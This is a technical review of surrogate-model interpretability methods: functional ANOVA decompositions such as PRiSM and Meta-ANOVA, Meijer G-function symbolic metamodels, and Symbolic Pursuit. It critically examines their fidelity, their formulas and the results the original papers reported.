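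For the synthetic test, Walters and colleagues generated 10,000 cases with nine inputs and defined four classification tasks, each depending on only two or three of the inputs. They drew the classes at random from known probabilities, so even the ideal classifier makes mistakes. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The table compares a neural network with the Lebesgue surrogate extracted from it, on 2,000 cases held out from training.

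| Task | Ideal AUC | Neural network | Surrogate | Terms kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle (two separate effects) | 0.666 | 0.660 | 0.661 | 2 |
| Exclusive or (one pure pair effect) | 0.671 | 0.669 | 0.670 | 1 |
| Logical and (single and pair effects) | 0.817 | 0.815 | 0.813 | 3 |
| Product of three inputs | 0.836 | 0.832 | 0.828 | 3 |

The surrogates recovered the right terms in the first three tasks. Surrogates extracted from other classifiers were less compact. The Dirac version kept 14 terms for a support vector machine trained on the exclusive-or task, although one would have been enough.

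Walters and colleagues included the fourth task to test PRiSM on a high-order effect, but it is an easy case. The probability of the positive class is the product of three inputs and rises with each of them. Single-input terms account for 73% of the variance of such a product, pair terms for 24% and the three-way term for only 3%. The split differs on the log-odds scale, but three single-input curves still came close to the ideal AUC. Walters and colleagues acknowledge that the product is not a pure interaction. The test therefore doesn't show how PRiSM would handle a classifier like the three-input example.

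The real datasets cover diabetes among women of Pima heritage, credit risk in Germany, and sensor records from NASA's space shuttle. The table gives AUC on test data, with the number of inputs or terms in brackets.

| Model | Pima Diabetes | German Credit | Statlog Shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.902 (7) | 0.815 (24) | 0.999 (6) |
| Surrogate, Dirac | 0.902 (5) | 0.818 (12) | 0.999 (3) |
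| Surrogate, Lebesgue | 0.889 (4) | 0.819 (12) | 0.999 (3) |
| Support vector machine | 0.817 (7) | 0.793 (24) | 0.999 (6) |
| Surrogate, Dirac | 0.884 (5) | 0.798 (13) | 0.998 (3) |
| Surrogate, Lebesgue | 0.896 (6) | 0.803 (12) | 0.998 (3) |
| Boosted trees | 0.816 (7) | 0.784 (24) | 1.000 (6) |
| Surrogate, Dirac | 0.847 (8) | 0.763 (10) | 0.998 (2) |
| Surrogate, Lebesgue | 0.881 (7) | 0.791 (9) | 0.997 (2) |

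Walters and colleagues conclude that making the models readable did not reduce performance, and the table supports this, at least for these datasets. The differences between models were not statistically significant. The Diabetes test set was small, and its exact size is unclear because the paper reports 314 training and 268 test cases, which do not add up to its stated total of 532.

But the table compares each model with the true classes, and the paper doesn't directly measure how closely each surrogate matches its classifier. On the Diabetes data, the support vector machine has an AUC of 0.817 and its Lebesgue surrogate 0.896. A perfect copy would also have scored 0.817, so the surrogate must rank some patients differently from the support vector machine. The higher AUC is useful to someone who wants a better diabetes model, but an auditor of the support vector machine would need to know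 which patients the two models rank differently.

### Meta-ANOVA and the search for larger interactions

PRiSM stops at pairs partly because the number of larger groups grows so quickly. Choi, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-ANOVA*, query the black box to find out which groups of inputs could interact, and fit terms only for those. Their importance score for a group of inputs j is

I(j) = average over xj of [variance of Dj f(x) as the other inputs vary]

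where f is the black box's output and Dj f is its derivative with respect to all the inputs in j. For a single input, Dj f is the slope along that input. If the slope is the same whatever the other inputs are, the score is zero and the input has no interactions. For a pair, Dj f is the mixed derivative, and a score of zero means that no larger group containing both inputs has a term of its own.

The procedure estimates a slope from two queries placed 0.1 apart, on inputs scaled from 0 to 1. A mixed derivative takes four queries for a pair of inputs and eight for a triple. The search starts with single inputs, then moves to pairs and triples. It considers a group only if every smaller group inside it scored above a threshold, which Choi and colleagues set at a tenth of the highest score.

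Scoring a pair by its mixed derivative measures the larger interactions the pair could belong to, not the size of its own term. This avoids the mistake in Shan and Wang's Theorem 1, which discards a triple when one of its pairs has no term. For example, with inputs uniform on [0, 1], the smooth function (x1 − 0.5)(x2 − 0.5)(x3 − 0.5) has no term for the pair x1 and x2, but the pair's mixed derivative varies with x3. The pair's score is therefore 1/12, and the triple stays in the search.

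Choi and colleagues prove that, as the training data grow, the estimated scores converge to those of the true function that generated the data. The proof assumes that this function is smooth and that the black box approaches it everywhere. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the interactions of a black box that has learned something false, although the procedure can still be run on one. Convergence slows with each additional input in the group.

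After the screening, Meta-ANOVA fits a small neural network for each surviving term, so that their sum matches the black box's outputs on the training inputs. In the three-input example with 1,000 evenly spread training cases, the screening would usually detect the triple, because it combines values from different cases and so queries both sides of the corner's edge. (A preliminary filter for inputs with little total effect could drop x2 and x3, which have only about 1% of the effect of x1, but it removed nothing in the five benchmark datasets.) But the fit uses only the training cases, and there is a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 lies in the corner. In that case, 4x1 − 2 matches all the data exactly, even if the screening has flagged the triple.

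In a test on ten synthetic functions, Meta-ANOVA's screening ranked the true pair interactions with an average AUC of 0.922, compared with 0.951 and 0.957 for two methods that use a neural network's weights. Screening also saved time on a German credit dataset with 61 inputs, where Meta-ANOVA took 204 seconds, including the screening, while fitting every single-input and pair term took 2,361 seconds.

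Like Walters and colleagues, Choi and colleagues compare the black box and the surrogate with the true outcomes. On three classification datasets, AUC fell from 0.787 for the black box to 0.778 for the surrogate, from 0.723 to 0.720, and from 0.996 to 0.994. They take these small losses as a sign that the surrogates approximate the black boxes closely, but their results on a regression dataset about abalone are evidence against this. A boosted-tree model had a mean squared error of 0.512 there, while its surrogates had errors between 0.418 and 0.427. The surrogates of a random forest and a neural network had almost the same errors as those of the boosted trees, although the three black boxes differed. The surrogates seem to have smoothed away some of the differences between the models, which helps them predict the outcomes but not imitate the black boxes.

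Interactions among more than two inputs sometimes matter a great deal. On California house prices, the surrogate's error was 0.224 with terms up to pairs, 0.200 with triples and 0.165 with four-way terms, against 0.164 for the black box. But the screening kept all 28 possible pairs and all 56 possible triples of the eight inputs, and only a preset cap limited the four-way terms to 20. The resulting sum has 112 terms, 76 of which can't be drawn as a curve or surface, so it is hard to call readable.

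### Reading the terms from a kernel

Someone who has a model's internals can sometimes compute the decomposition without any queries. Bastian and Rabitz (2018), in *High Dimensional Model Representation as a Glass Box in Supervised Machine Learning*, do this for kernel machines, the family that includes support vector machines. A kernel machine scores a case x by comparing it with training cases:

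f(x) = Σ ξk · K(x, xk)

Here K is the kernel, a measure of similarity, and the weights ξk come from training. A polynomial kernel is K(x, x′) = (γ x·x′ + c)^d. Expanding it turns f into an ordinary polynomial whose coefficients depend only on the weights and the training cases. The distribution of the inputs determines how each term is divided among the component functions.

For instance, a kernel of degree two can produce the earlier score, 2x1 + 4x1x2. If the inputs are independent with averages 0.5 and 0.4, the product splits as follows:

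x1x2 = 0.2 + 0.4(x1 − 0.5) + 0.5(x2 − 0.4) + (x1 − 0.5)(x2 − 0.4)

Collecting everything that depends on x1 alone gives 3.6x1 − 1.8, the same as the Lebesgue term in the table above. The kernel also shows that the model has no three-way interaction anywhere, because a polynomial of degree two has no product of three inputs. No finite number of queries can establish this.

This requires the kernel, the weights and the training cases, which an outside auditor rarely has. It is also harder for the popular radial basis kernel, whose expansion has infinitely many terms. Van Belle and Lisboa, in *White box radial basis function classifiers with component selection*, truncate the expansion after the pair terms and train a new support vector machine with the shortened kernel. On an exclusive-or problem with ten inputs, their classifier reached an AUC of 0.997, compared with 0.947 for the standard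 kernel. Their method produces a new, readable classifier rather than a surrogate for an existing one.

Bastian and Rabitz also decompose ensembles of regression trees, though the decomposition can only recover what the trees have learned. On a test function where one pair interaction accounts for 24% of the variance, decomposing boosted trees gave an estimate of about 20%, and random forests did much worse.

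### Dependent inputs and recent work

The subtraction rule that produces the Lebesgue terms separates the effects cleanly only if the inputs are independent. Bastian and Rabitz state that it doesn't hold for correlated inputs, yet PRiSM applies it to the unmodified training data. In the shuttle data, two inputs have a correlation of −0.875. Changing one while holding the other fixed creates cases that may never occur in practice, and the curve depends on the black box's outputs for those cases.

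Even a decomposition designed for correlated inputs can be hard to interpret. In Bastian and Rabitz's analysis of California house prices, the variance of the latitude-only term equals 70% of the output's variance. That term's covariance with the others, mainly longitude, subtracts 54 percentage points, leaving a net contribution of 16%.

Much of the recent work deals with how to make the terms of the decomposition unique. *SAILS* (2026), a method for analysing interactions in regression models, sets out the conditions for this. When the inputs are independent, every term must average to zero over each of its inputs, and when they are correlated, that average must be weighted, for example by the joint density of the inputs. Tan and Li (2025), in *Effect Decomposition of Functional-Output Computer Experiments via Orthogonal Additive Gaussian Processes*, obtain separate effects from the data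 without assuming an input distribution, and test their method on engineering simulations.

*Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) comes closer to the black-box classifier setting. It gives explicit building blocks for the terms, so only their coefficients need to be estimated from queried outputs, using least squares. The paper doesn't analyse how quickly these estimates improve with more queries.

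For categorical inputs, *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) computes the decomposition exactly from a black box, whatever the dependence between inputs. It also points out that, for any method of this kind, more than one decomposition fits the data when many combinations of categories never occur. If every applicant who rents a home is under 30 and every owner is older, a lower score for young renters could be an effect of age, of renting or of the two together.

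## Symbolic metamodels built from Meijer G-functions

PRiSM's surrogates are sets of curves and surfaces that a reader has to plot. Alaa and van der Schaar wanted an equation that a clinician could write on paper. Their method, presented at NeurIPS in 2019, starts from a template of adjustable one-variable functions. Depending on its parameters, each function can become a power, an exponential, a logarithm or something less familiar. An optimiser changes the parameters until the formula matches the black-box model's outputs. The method is meant for models with a small or moderate number of inputs with clear meanings, such as age or blood pressure.

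### The fitting problem

Suppose f is the trained model and each of its d inputs runs from 0 to 1. The user first chooses a class of formulas that count as readable. There are four classes, each containing the one before: polynomials, algebraic expressions (which also allow roots and fractions), closed-form expressions (which add functions such as exponentials and sines) and analytic expressions (which add special functions such as Bessel functions). The best metamodel is the formula g in the chosen class with the smallest loss:

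loss = ∫ (g(x) − f(x))² dx, where x ranges over the unit cube [0, 1]^d

The loss is the average squared difference between the formula and the model over all possible inputs. In the three-input example, 4x1 − 2 has a loss of 0.016.

The class of closed-form formulas is hard to search because there is no obvious way to move in small steps from one formula, such as x1² + x2², to another, such as sin(x1)·cos(x2). Symbolic regression usually avoids this problem with genetic programming, which Abroshan and colleagues describe. The program starts with a population of random formulas, keeps those that fit best, swaps parts between them and replaces other parts at random. The user must supply the building blocks in advance, and each new block enlarges the search space.

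Alaa and van der Schaar replaced this search with a single formula whose shape depends on real-valued parameters. The optimiser can then use gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts every parameter slightly to lower the loss. Marcinkevičs and Vogt call this an elegant way to restate symbolic regression. The method needs a way to reduce a function of many inputs to functions of one input, and a family of one-input functions flexible enough to include the familiar ones.

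### Kolmogorov's superposition theorem

In 1957 Andrey Kolmogorov published a theorem about continuous functions of several variables. It states that one can build any such function from continuous functions of one variable, using only addition to combine them. For d inputs between 0 and 1, the construction is

f(x1, …, xd) = Σ Oi( Ii1(x1) + Ii2(x2) + … + Iid(xd) ), with i running from 0 to 2d

Each inner function I takes one input. Each outer function O takes the sum of d inner functions. Multiplication shows how addition can be enough:

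x1x2 = (x1 + x2)²/4 − (x1 − x2)²/4

The inner functions here are x1, x2 and −x2, and the outer functions are u²/4 and −u²/4. The formula computes the product of x1 and x2 while combining the two variables only by addition. An arbitrary function of five inputs may need 11 outer and 55 inner functions.

The theorem guarantees that suitable one-variable functions exist, but they may be impossible to interpret. The inner functions in known constructions are very irregular, and the theorem is false if all the functions must have continuous derivatives. Alaa and van der Schaar note that the decomposition can approximate any continuous function. They also cite a 1989 paper on neural networks by Girosi and Poggio, who call Kolmogorov's theorem irrelevant in the title.

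### Meijer G-functions

For the one-variable functions, Alaa and van der Schaar use a family that the mathematician Cornelis Meijer introduced in 1936. A Meijer G-function is an integral along a path in the complex plane:

G(x) = (1/2πi) ∫ (N(s)/D(s)) · x^s ds

N(s) = Γ(b1 − s)…Γ(bm − s) · Γ(1 − a1 + s)…Γ(1 − an + s)

D(s) = Γ(1 − b(m+1) + s)…Γ(1 − bq + s) · Γ(a(n+1) − s)…Γ(ap − s)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The integers m, n, p and q determine how many gamma factors are in the numerator and denominator. The real numbers a1 to ap and b1 to bq are the parameters that gradient descent can adjust.

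The simplest interesting case has m = q = 1, n = p = 0 and b1 = 0, which leaves only Γ(−s)·x^s under the integral. Γ(−s) is infinite at s = 0, 1, 2, 3, …, and these points respectively contribute the terms 1, −x, x²/2, −x³/6, and so on, which sum to e^(−x). Other settings of these parameters give other familiar functions.

| m, n, p, q | a | b | G(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3, 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 | x |
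| 1, 0, 0, 1 | none | 0 | e^(−x) |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | none | 2 | x²·e^(−x) |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | x/(1 + x)² |
| 1, 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | log(1 + x) |

Gradient descent can move from the second row to the third by raising b from 0 to 2, and every value in between gives a readable function, x^b·e^(−x). It can't move from the exponential to the logarithm, because those rows have different integers and the integers are fixed before the descent begins. The method therefore requires fewer choices in advance than genetic programming, but the integers still limit which functions it can find.

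Most parameter settings in the larger families of G-functions give unreadable expressions. Abroshan and colleagues object that a G-function has no familiar closed form for almost all parameter values, so training will rarely produce one that does.

### The fitting procedure

1. Draw n points uniformly at random from the unit cube and query the model at each. Uniform draws give implausible cases as much weight as common ones.
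2. Compute the metamodel's output at the same points and the average squared difference from the model's outputs.
3. Adjust the parameters by gradient descent until they converge.
4. Check whether every one-variable function belongs to the class the user chose. If so, return the formula.
5. If not, try random changes to the parameters within a small distance of their trained values, and look for a setting that does belong to the class.
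6. If none turns up, replace the formula with a Chebyshev polynomial approximation, which keeps the largest error close to the smallest possible for a polynomial of its degree.

The third step is practical because the derivative of a G-function with respect to one of its parameters is approximately another G-function. But depending on where it starts, gradient descent may stop at a formula that is better than similar formulas but not the best overall. Convexity would rule this out, but a conference reviewer of Alaa and van der Schaar's paper pointed out that nothing guarantees that this fitting problem is convex.

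The fifth step looks unlikely to succeed in the larger families. Where only isolated parameter settings give readable functions, a random change has almost no chance of reaching one exactly, unless the software also rounds the parameters. In those cases, the polynomial from the sixth step may be the usual result. A polynomial is easy to evaluate, but it can hide the model's functional form, which Alaa and van der Schaar set out to discover.

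### The gap between the theorem and the implementation

Alaa and van der Schaar analyse the full Kolmogorov construction but don't use it in practice. Their implementation has a single sum, and its outer function is the identity, which returns its input unchanged. To allow for interactions, they add functions of the products of pairs:

g(x) = Σ gi(xi) + Σ gij(xi·xj)

With five inputs, this takes 15 one-variable functions instead of 66. Abroshan and colleagues regard the full construction as impractical even for moderate numbers of inputs, partly because G-functions take a lot of computation to evaluate. However, Kolmogorov's theorem doesn't apply to the reduced version, which, as they point out, can't represent the product x1x2x3.

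It can't represent every interaction between two inputs either. For example, no choice of g1, g2 and g12 can reproduce x1²x2 exactly. The single-input terms g1 and g2 contribute nothing to the mixed derivative with respect to x1 and x2, and g12 is a function of the product x1x2, so its mixed derivative depends only on that product. The mixed derivative of x1²x2 is 2x1, which is 1 at (0.5, 0.8) and 1.6 at (0.8, 0.5), although the product is 0.4 at both points. PRiSM's pair terms aren't restricted to functions of the product.

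The illustration that opens the 2019 paper also falls outside the implemented form. It is an invented formula for the risk of cardiovascular disease, where x1 is age and x2 is blood pressure:

risk = x1x2(1 − x2·e^(−x1))

The mixed derivative is 0.51 at (0.5, 0.8) and 1 at (1, 0.4), and the product is again 0.4 at both. Two outer functions and four inner ones would be enough for an exact match:

risk = exp(log x1 + log x2) − exp(log x1 − x1 + 2·log x2)

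Alaa and van der Schaar's diagram of this example also uses six functions, but the exponentials are outer functions, which the implementation leaves out.

The fit also depends on how the inputs are coded. The formula can reproduce (x1x2)², but reversing the scale of x2 turns this function into x1²(1 − x2)², which the formula can only approximate.

The three-input example shows how much error the metamodel's form alone can cause, even with unlimited queries. Its pair terms are more restricted than PRiSM's, so even its best fit can't lower the corner's average score by more than PRiSM did, which was about 1.08 instead of 4. The average score there would stay above 0.7, which means approval.

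### Importance and interactions from a Taylor expansion

Once a formula exists, calculus can answer many of the questions for which people use separate explanation methods. Alaa and van der Schaar expand the metamodel around the case of interest, x0, as a Taylor series. For two inputs, the first terms are

g(x) ≈ g(x0) + g1·(x1 − x0,1) + g2·(x2 − x0,2) + g12·(x1 − x0,1)(x2 − x0,2) + squared terms

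Here g1 and g2 are the slopes along each input at x0, which measure how much each input matters near that case, and g12 is the mixed derivative, which measures how the inputs interact. In their view, LIME corresponds to stopping the expansion after the slope terms.

For the cardiovascular formula, the derivatives are

g1 = x2 − x2²(1 − x1)·e^(−x1)

g2 = x1 − 2x1x2·e^(−x1)

g12 = 1 − 2x2(1 − x1)·e^(−x1)

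| Patient (age, blood pressure) | Slope for age | Slope for blood pressure | Mixed derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 0.2, 0.9 | 0.37 | −0.09 | −0.18 |

For the first patient, age matters about twice as much as blood pressure. For the second, the formula implies that higher blood pressure lowers the risk. Setting g2 to zero shows that this happens whenever x2 is above e^(x1)/2, which is 0.61 for a patient at 0.2 on the age scale. A doctor would probably reject the formula on seeing this. The formula is only an illustration, but the same check on a real metamodel takes a few lines of algebra, while queries would reveal such a problem only if they included patients it affects.

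The paper splits the second-order terms by multiplying out the interaction and crediting part of it to each input, which can be misleading. For the first patient, 0.70(x1 − 0.5)(x2 − 0.5) contains the term −0.35x2, which goes to blood pressure and changes its coefficient from 0.20 to −0.15, even though a small rise in this patient's blood pressure still raises the risk. The slopes avoid this problem, and the paper's experiments on feature importance use only first-order terms.

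The paper also presents the metamodel as a way to measure interactions among three or more inputs without extra computation. The full construction can do this, but every term in the implemented formula contains at most two inputs, so the derivative that measures a three-way interaction is always zero, even when the black-box model has such an interaction.

All these quantities describe the surrogate. A small loss doesn't guarantee that they also describe the model, because the loss compares outputs, not slopes. A tree ensemble has no useful slopes, so any slope comes from the surrogate's smooth formula.

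### Tests on four known functions

In the first experiment, Alaa and van der Schaar fitted metamodels to four functions of one variable and compared them with symbolic regression by genetic programming. J0 in the last row is a Bessel function, a damped wave common in physics.

| Function | Closed-form metamodel | R² | R² with polynomials only | Genetic programming | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
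| e^(−3x) | x^0.000004 · e^(−2.99x) | 0.999 | 0.995 | x² − 1.9x + 0.9 | 0.970 |
| x/(x + 1)² | x/(x + 1)² | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.7x/(x² + 0.9x + 0.75) | 0.981 |
| sin(x) | 1.4x^1.12 | 0.999 | 0.999 | −0.17x² + x + 0.016 | 0.998 |
| J0(10√x) | a modified Bessel function of order 0.0003 | 0.999 | −4.75 | −x(x − 0.773) | 0.116 |

They conclude that the metamodels are generally more accurate and expressive than those from genetic programming. The metamodel recovered the exponential and the fraction almost perfectly, while genetic programming found neither. Most of the difference in accuracy comes from the Bessel function, since genetic programming reached an R² of at least 0.97 on the other three functions.

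The choice of functions favours the metamodel. All four are G-functions, apart from constant factors and a rescaled or squared argument, so the test shows that the method can find functions of the kind it is built from. Each function also has only one input, so the test does not cover interactions between inputs.

Two of the entries look wrong. At x = 1, the formula 1.4x^1.12 gives 1.4, while sin(1) is 0.84. The printed formula has an R² of about −0.11 over the range from 0 to 1, so either the formula or the reported 0.999 is a mistake. The value of −4.75 for the Bessel function is also odd, because a constant equal to the function's average is a polynomial with an R² of 0, so the best polynomial can't have an R² below 0. The procedure evidently didn't find the polynomial with the smallest loss.

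### Feature ranking

The second experiment used three synthetic datasets with 10 features and 1,000 cases each, in which only some features affect the label. Alaa and van der Schaar trained a neural network with 200 hidden units on each dataset, fitted a metamodel to the network and used the Taylor expansion to rank the features for every case. They scored each method by the median rank it gave to the features that affect the label. If there are two such features, a perfect ranking puts them first and second, with a median of 1.5.

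Alaa and van der Schaar compared the metamodel with SHAP, LIME, genetic symbolic regression, DeepLIFT (which traces a network's output back through its layers) and L2X (which trains a second model to select the informative features). They report the results only as box plots, and describe the metamodel as competitive with L2X, which was designed for this task, and more accurate than symbolic regression. The test compares the rankings with the features that determine the labels, not with those the network used, so it measures accuracy rather than fidelity.

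### Predicting breast cancer mortality

The clinical experiment used records of 2,000 breast cancer patients from the UK cancer registry. Alaa and van der Schaar trained XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, to predict death within five years. The text lists five features: age, number of affected lymph nodes, tumour size, tumour grade and oestrogen-receptor status. The results chart also includes HER2 status and whether screening detected the cancer.

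In five-fold cross-validation, XGBoost reached an AUC of 0.833 ± 0.02. PREDICT, which they describe as the risk equation most commonly used in current practice, reached 0.762 ± 0.02. They then fitted a closed-form metamodel to each and compared the feature rankings. They infer from the differences that PREDICT overweights some features and underweights others, which may explain why XGBoost does better. They also report that the XGBoost metamodel helped them understand how receptor status, lymph nodes and tumour size combine to affect risk.

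Alaa and van der Schaar argue that a metamodel lets clinicians use XGBoost's accurate predictions as the explicit equation that guidelines call for. But the AUC of 0.833 belongs to XGBoost, not to the metamodel that clinicians would use. The main text doesn't give the metamodel's AUC, its fidelity to XGBoost, or the equation itself. Some comparison existed earlier, because one reviewer of the submitted version mentioned a "moderate loss" in predictive performance. Without the figures, a reader can't tell how much of XGBoost's 0.071 lead over PREDICT the equation keeps. The comparison of feature rankings depends on the same missing information, since both rankings come from the metamodels.

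The reviewers of Alaa and van der Schaar's paper agreed that it was a valuable contribution, but they were mainly concerned about its limited evaluation and whether its formulas are interpretable. One reviewer doubted that combinations of Bessel functions would help most practitioners and asked for a systematic way to trade simplicity against accuracy. The same reviewer wanted comparisons with HDMR and ANOVA-type models, which the published main text doesn't include. Another asked how many inputs the method can handle, how much its results vary between runs and whether it is limited to additive formulas. Two of the three reviewers raised their scores after the authors replied, though one of the two kept some reservations about interpretability. Later methods, including Symbolic Pursuit and the expression trees of Abroshan and colleagues, change the form of the formula to address some of these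 limits.

### An application to COVID-19

Jana, Minacapelli and colleagues (2021), in *Global and Local Interpretation of black-box Machine Learning models to determine prognostic*, reported the kind of figures that are missing from the breast cancer experiment. They trained a random forest and two boosted-tree models, LightGBM and XGBoost, on data from hospital patients with COVID-19. The models use 20 features to predict a severe outcome (death, intensive care or mechanical ventilation). Of the 392 patients, 118 were in the test set, and 36 of those had a severe outcome.

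The metamodel of the random forest begins and ends like this, where each feature runs from 0 to 1:

risk = 1/(5.63·e^z)

z = 0.2293(kidney injury)³(albumin)³ − 0.0488(kidney injury)³(kidney filtration rate)³ + … − 0.0007(ECG interval)

The cubes of products suggest that the software replaced the G-functions with polynomials. With 20 features and 190 pairs of features, the implemented form contains 210 one-variable functions. If each becomes a cubic, z can have up to 630 terms. Such a formula is explicit, but too long for anyone to understand by reading it. The printed formula also doesn't keep the risk below 1. A "1 +" may be missing from the denominator, but this wouldn't affect the AUC because the ranking of patients would stay the same.

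To find the most important features, Jana and colleagues ranked the coefficients of the terms that contain a single feature. Bilirubin came first for the random forest, with a coefficient of 0.00919. Since bilirubin ranges from 0 to 1, this term can change the predicted risk by less than 1%. The ranking leaves out the product of altered mental status and the liver enzyme AST, which has a coefficient of 3.81 and can alone change the risk by a factor of 45. Acute kidney injury, the most important feature in all three original models, is not among the top five features in the random forest's metamodel.

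Jana and colleagues report that their metamodels uncovered two important factors that the original models had missed: bilirubin and D-dimer, a marker of blood clotting. They cite medical studies that link both to severe COVID-19. However, a metamodel learns only from the original model's outputs. If it gives weight to a factor that the original model hardly uses, a poor fit or a misleading way of ranking features is a more likely explanation than a real discovery.

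The AUC figures also suggest that the fit was imperfect.

| Model | AUC of the original | AUC of the metamodel | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.829 | 0.790 | 0.039 |
| LightGBM | 0.833 | 0.763 | 0.070 |
| XGBoost | 0.820 | 0.752 | 0.068 |

With 36 severe cases, each AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.045, so the size of each loss is uncertain. Jana and colleagues attribute the losses to their small dataset and the large number of possible G-functions. Dataset size would limit the metamodel only if they fitted it to the patient records, because they could query a trained model on any number of new inputs. In the breast cancer experiment, a loss as large as the one for XGBoost here would erase almost all of the equation's advantage over PREDICT.

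## Symbolic Pursuit and expression trees

The 2019 method needs 55 one-variable functions for a model with ten inputs. Two direct successors aim for shorter or more familiar formulas. *Learning outside the Black-Box*, by Crabbe and colleagues, introduces Symbolic Pursuit, which keeps the 2019 method's adjustable functions, called Meijer G-functions, but adds them one at a time. Abroshan and colleagues replace them with trees of ordinary functions such as sines and exponentials. Both papers measure fidelity only on regression models and known formulas, not on classifiers.

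### Projection pursuit

Symbolic Pursuit adapts projection pursuit, a statistical technique from 1981. The surrogate is a sum of curves, and each curve takes a weighted sum of the inputs:

f̂(x) = g1(v1·x) + g2(v2·x) + …

For two inputs, v1·x stands for a weight times x1 plus another weight times x2. The fitting goes in stages:

1. Find the weights and the curve that best match the black box's outputs.
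2. Subtract this term from the outputs, which leaves a residual.
3. Fit the next term to the residual.
4. Refit the earlier terms one by one, because a new term can change what the others should be.
5. Stop when a new term no longer shrinks the residual enough.

Gradient descent can't change the integers that define a type of G-function, so Symbolic Pursuit fits each term under several integer settings and keeps the best. In *Supplementary Material for Learning outside the Black-Box*, Crabbe, Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove that five settings cover powers, exponentials, logarithms and most other familiar functions. Trying five settings for one term is easy, but the 2019 method fits all its functions at once, so with ten inputs it would have 5^55 combinations to try. To save time, the Symbolic Pursuit experiments use only three of the five settings, which, according to the supplement's proof,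 leaves out log(1 + z) and 1/(1 + z).

The 2019 method needs extra terms to represent interactions between inputs, whereas projection pursuit can represent them with nonlinear functions of weighted sums of inputs. The identity that builds x1x2 from the squares of x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 already has this form. Similarly, x1²x2, which the 2019 formula can't represent exactly, equals ((x1 + x2)³ − (x1 − x2)³ − 2x2³)/6. Writing a product of three inputs this way takes four cubes.

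Abroshan and colleagues nevertheless claim that Symbolic Pursuit can't represent x1x2. The identity contradicts them, although the actual method needs three terms instead of two. It evaluates G-functions only between 0 and 1, so it rescales each weighted sum and sets negative values to zero. The square of x1 − x2 then disappears wherever x2 is larger, and a third term has to supply it:

x1x2 = ((x1 + x2)² − [x1 − x2]² − [x2 − x1]²)/4

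where the square brackets set negative values to zero. The identity shows that a suitable formula exists, not that the fitting procedure will find it. Abroshan and colleagues have a better point about readability: someone looking at the weights alone would see that both inputs matter, but not that the model multiplies them.

### Where the queries come from

The 2019 method queries points spread evenly over the unit cube, whereas Symbolic Pursuit queries points closer to the training data. For each query, it picks two training cases at random and evaluates the black box at a randomly weighted average of them. It draws the split between the two weights from a Beta(0.2, 0.2) distribution, which favours uneven splits, so one case has at least 90% of the weight in about two-thirds of the queries.

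Crabbe and colleagues chose this as a compromise. They expected that fitting to the training cases would tend to produce another predictive model instead of an interpretation, but they also wanted to avoid inputs unrelated to those cases. The method requires the training cases as well as query access, and an outside auditor may not have them. It also places fewer queries in some regions. If the training cases in the three-input example are evenly spread, about 6 in 10,000 blended queries land in the corner where all inputs exceed 0.9, compared with 10 in 10,000 uniform draws.

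### Fidelity and number of terms

*Learning outside the Black-Box* tests the method on five public regression datasets. For each dataset, Crabbe and colleagues trained a neural network and a support vector machine (SVM) with default settings on five random splits of the data. The table gives average R² on held-out cases.

| Dataset | Black box | Black box against truth | Surrogate against black box | Surrogate against truth | Terms in the five runs |
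|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | Network | 0.179 | 0.964 | 0.179 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 1 |
| Yacht | Network | 0.426 | 0.978 | 0.413 | 2, 2, 2, 1, 2 |
| Boston | Network | 0.681 | 0.952 | 0.660 | 1, 3, 3, 3, 2 |
| Energy | Network | 0.926 | 0.988 | 0.918 | 2, 2, 2, 1, 2 |
| Concrete | Network | 0.538 | 0.988 | 0.533 | 1, 2, 3, 2, 3 |
| Wine | SVM | 0.331 | 0.904 | 0.301 | 1, 2, 1, 1, 1 |
| Yacht | SVM | 0.555 | 0.973 | 0.547 | 3, 1, 2, 2, 2 |
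| Boston | SVM | 0.740 | 0.984 | 0.724 | 3, 3, 2, 1, 2 |
| Energy | SVM | 0.928 | 0.985 | 0.913 | 2, 3, 2, 3, 2 |
| Concrete | SVM | 0.676 | 0.971 | 0.623 | 3, 5, 3, 1, 5 |

Crabbe and colleagues say that one to five terms are enough, and the table supports this, with 48 of the 50 surrogates having three terms or fewer. Unlike the breast cancer paper, this paper reports fidelity, which is high throughout.

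But some of these black boxes may have been easy to imitate. The wine network explains only 18% of the variance in wine quality, and in four of five runs a single term, which is one curve applied to one weighted sum, was enough to copy it. An ordinary linear surrogate might have come close too. The paper doesn't report one for these models, so we can't tell from the table how much the G-functions contribute.

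In a separate test, the black box was a weighted sum of three inputs, and each explanation method had to recover the weights. Symbolic Pursuit had an average squared error of 0.02, while LIME and SHAP both had 0.66. The comparison is unfair to SHAP because a SHAP value measures how far an input moves one prediction from the average, which depends on the input's value as well as its weight. SHAP would therefore fail this test even if it worked perfectly.

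Crabbe and colleagues state two limits of Symbolic Pursuit for classifiers. Its surrogates are continuous, so they may not suit tree-based models, whose outputs change in jumps. The method also may not suit classification unless the classifier supplies probabilities instead of decisions.

### Whether anyone can read a fitted G-function

The example that Crabbe and colleagues work through is a two-term surrogate of the wine network. They could not express either G-function in familiar terms, so they print a Taylor expansion around one particular wine instead:

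quality ≈ 1.001 − 0.2339z1 + 0.3280z2 + 0.0623z1² − 0.0002z2²

z1 = X1 − 0.72·alcohol + 0.69·density + 0.62·(total sulphur dioxide) + … − 0.71

z2 = 0.66·pH + 0.63·density + 0.44·alcohol + 0.34·X1 + … − 1

Both z1 and z2 contain all eleven inputs. (The paper calls X1 fixed acidity, but in the dataset's usual order it is volatile acidity.) Some arithmetic shows that alcohol has the largest total weight, 0.31, followed by sulphates and pH. LIME picks the same three inputs for this wine. The squared terms also give information about interactions, which LIME doesn't.

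However, the formula holds only near that wine. For a different wine, the reader needs software to differentiate the G-functions again. Crabbe and colleagues criticise LIME and polynomial approximations because these methods can't show, for example, that a model is exponential over its whole range, but their own printed formula has the same limitation.

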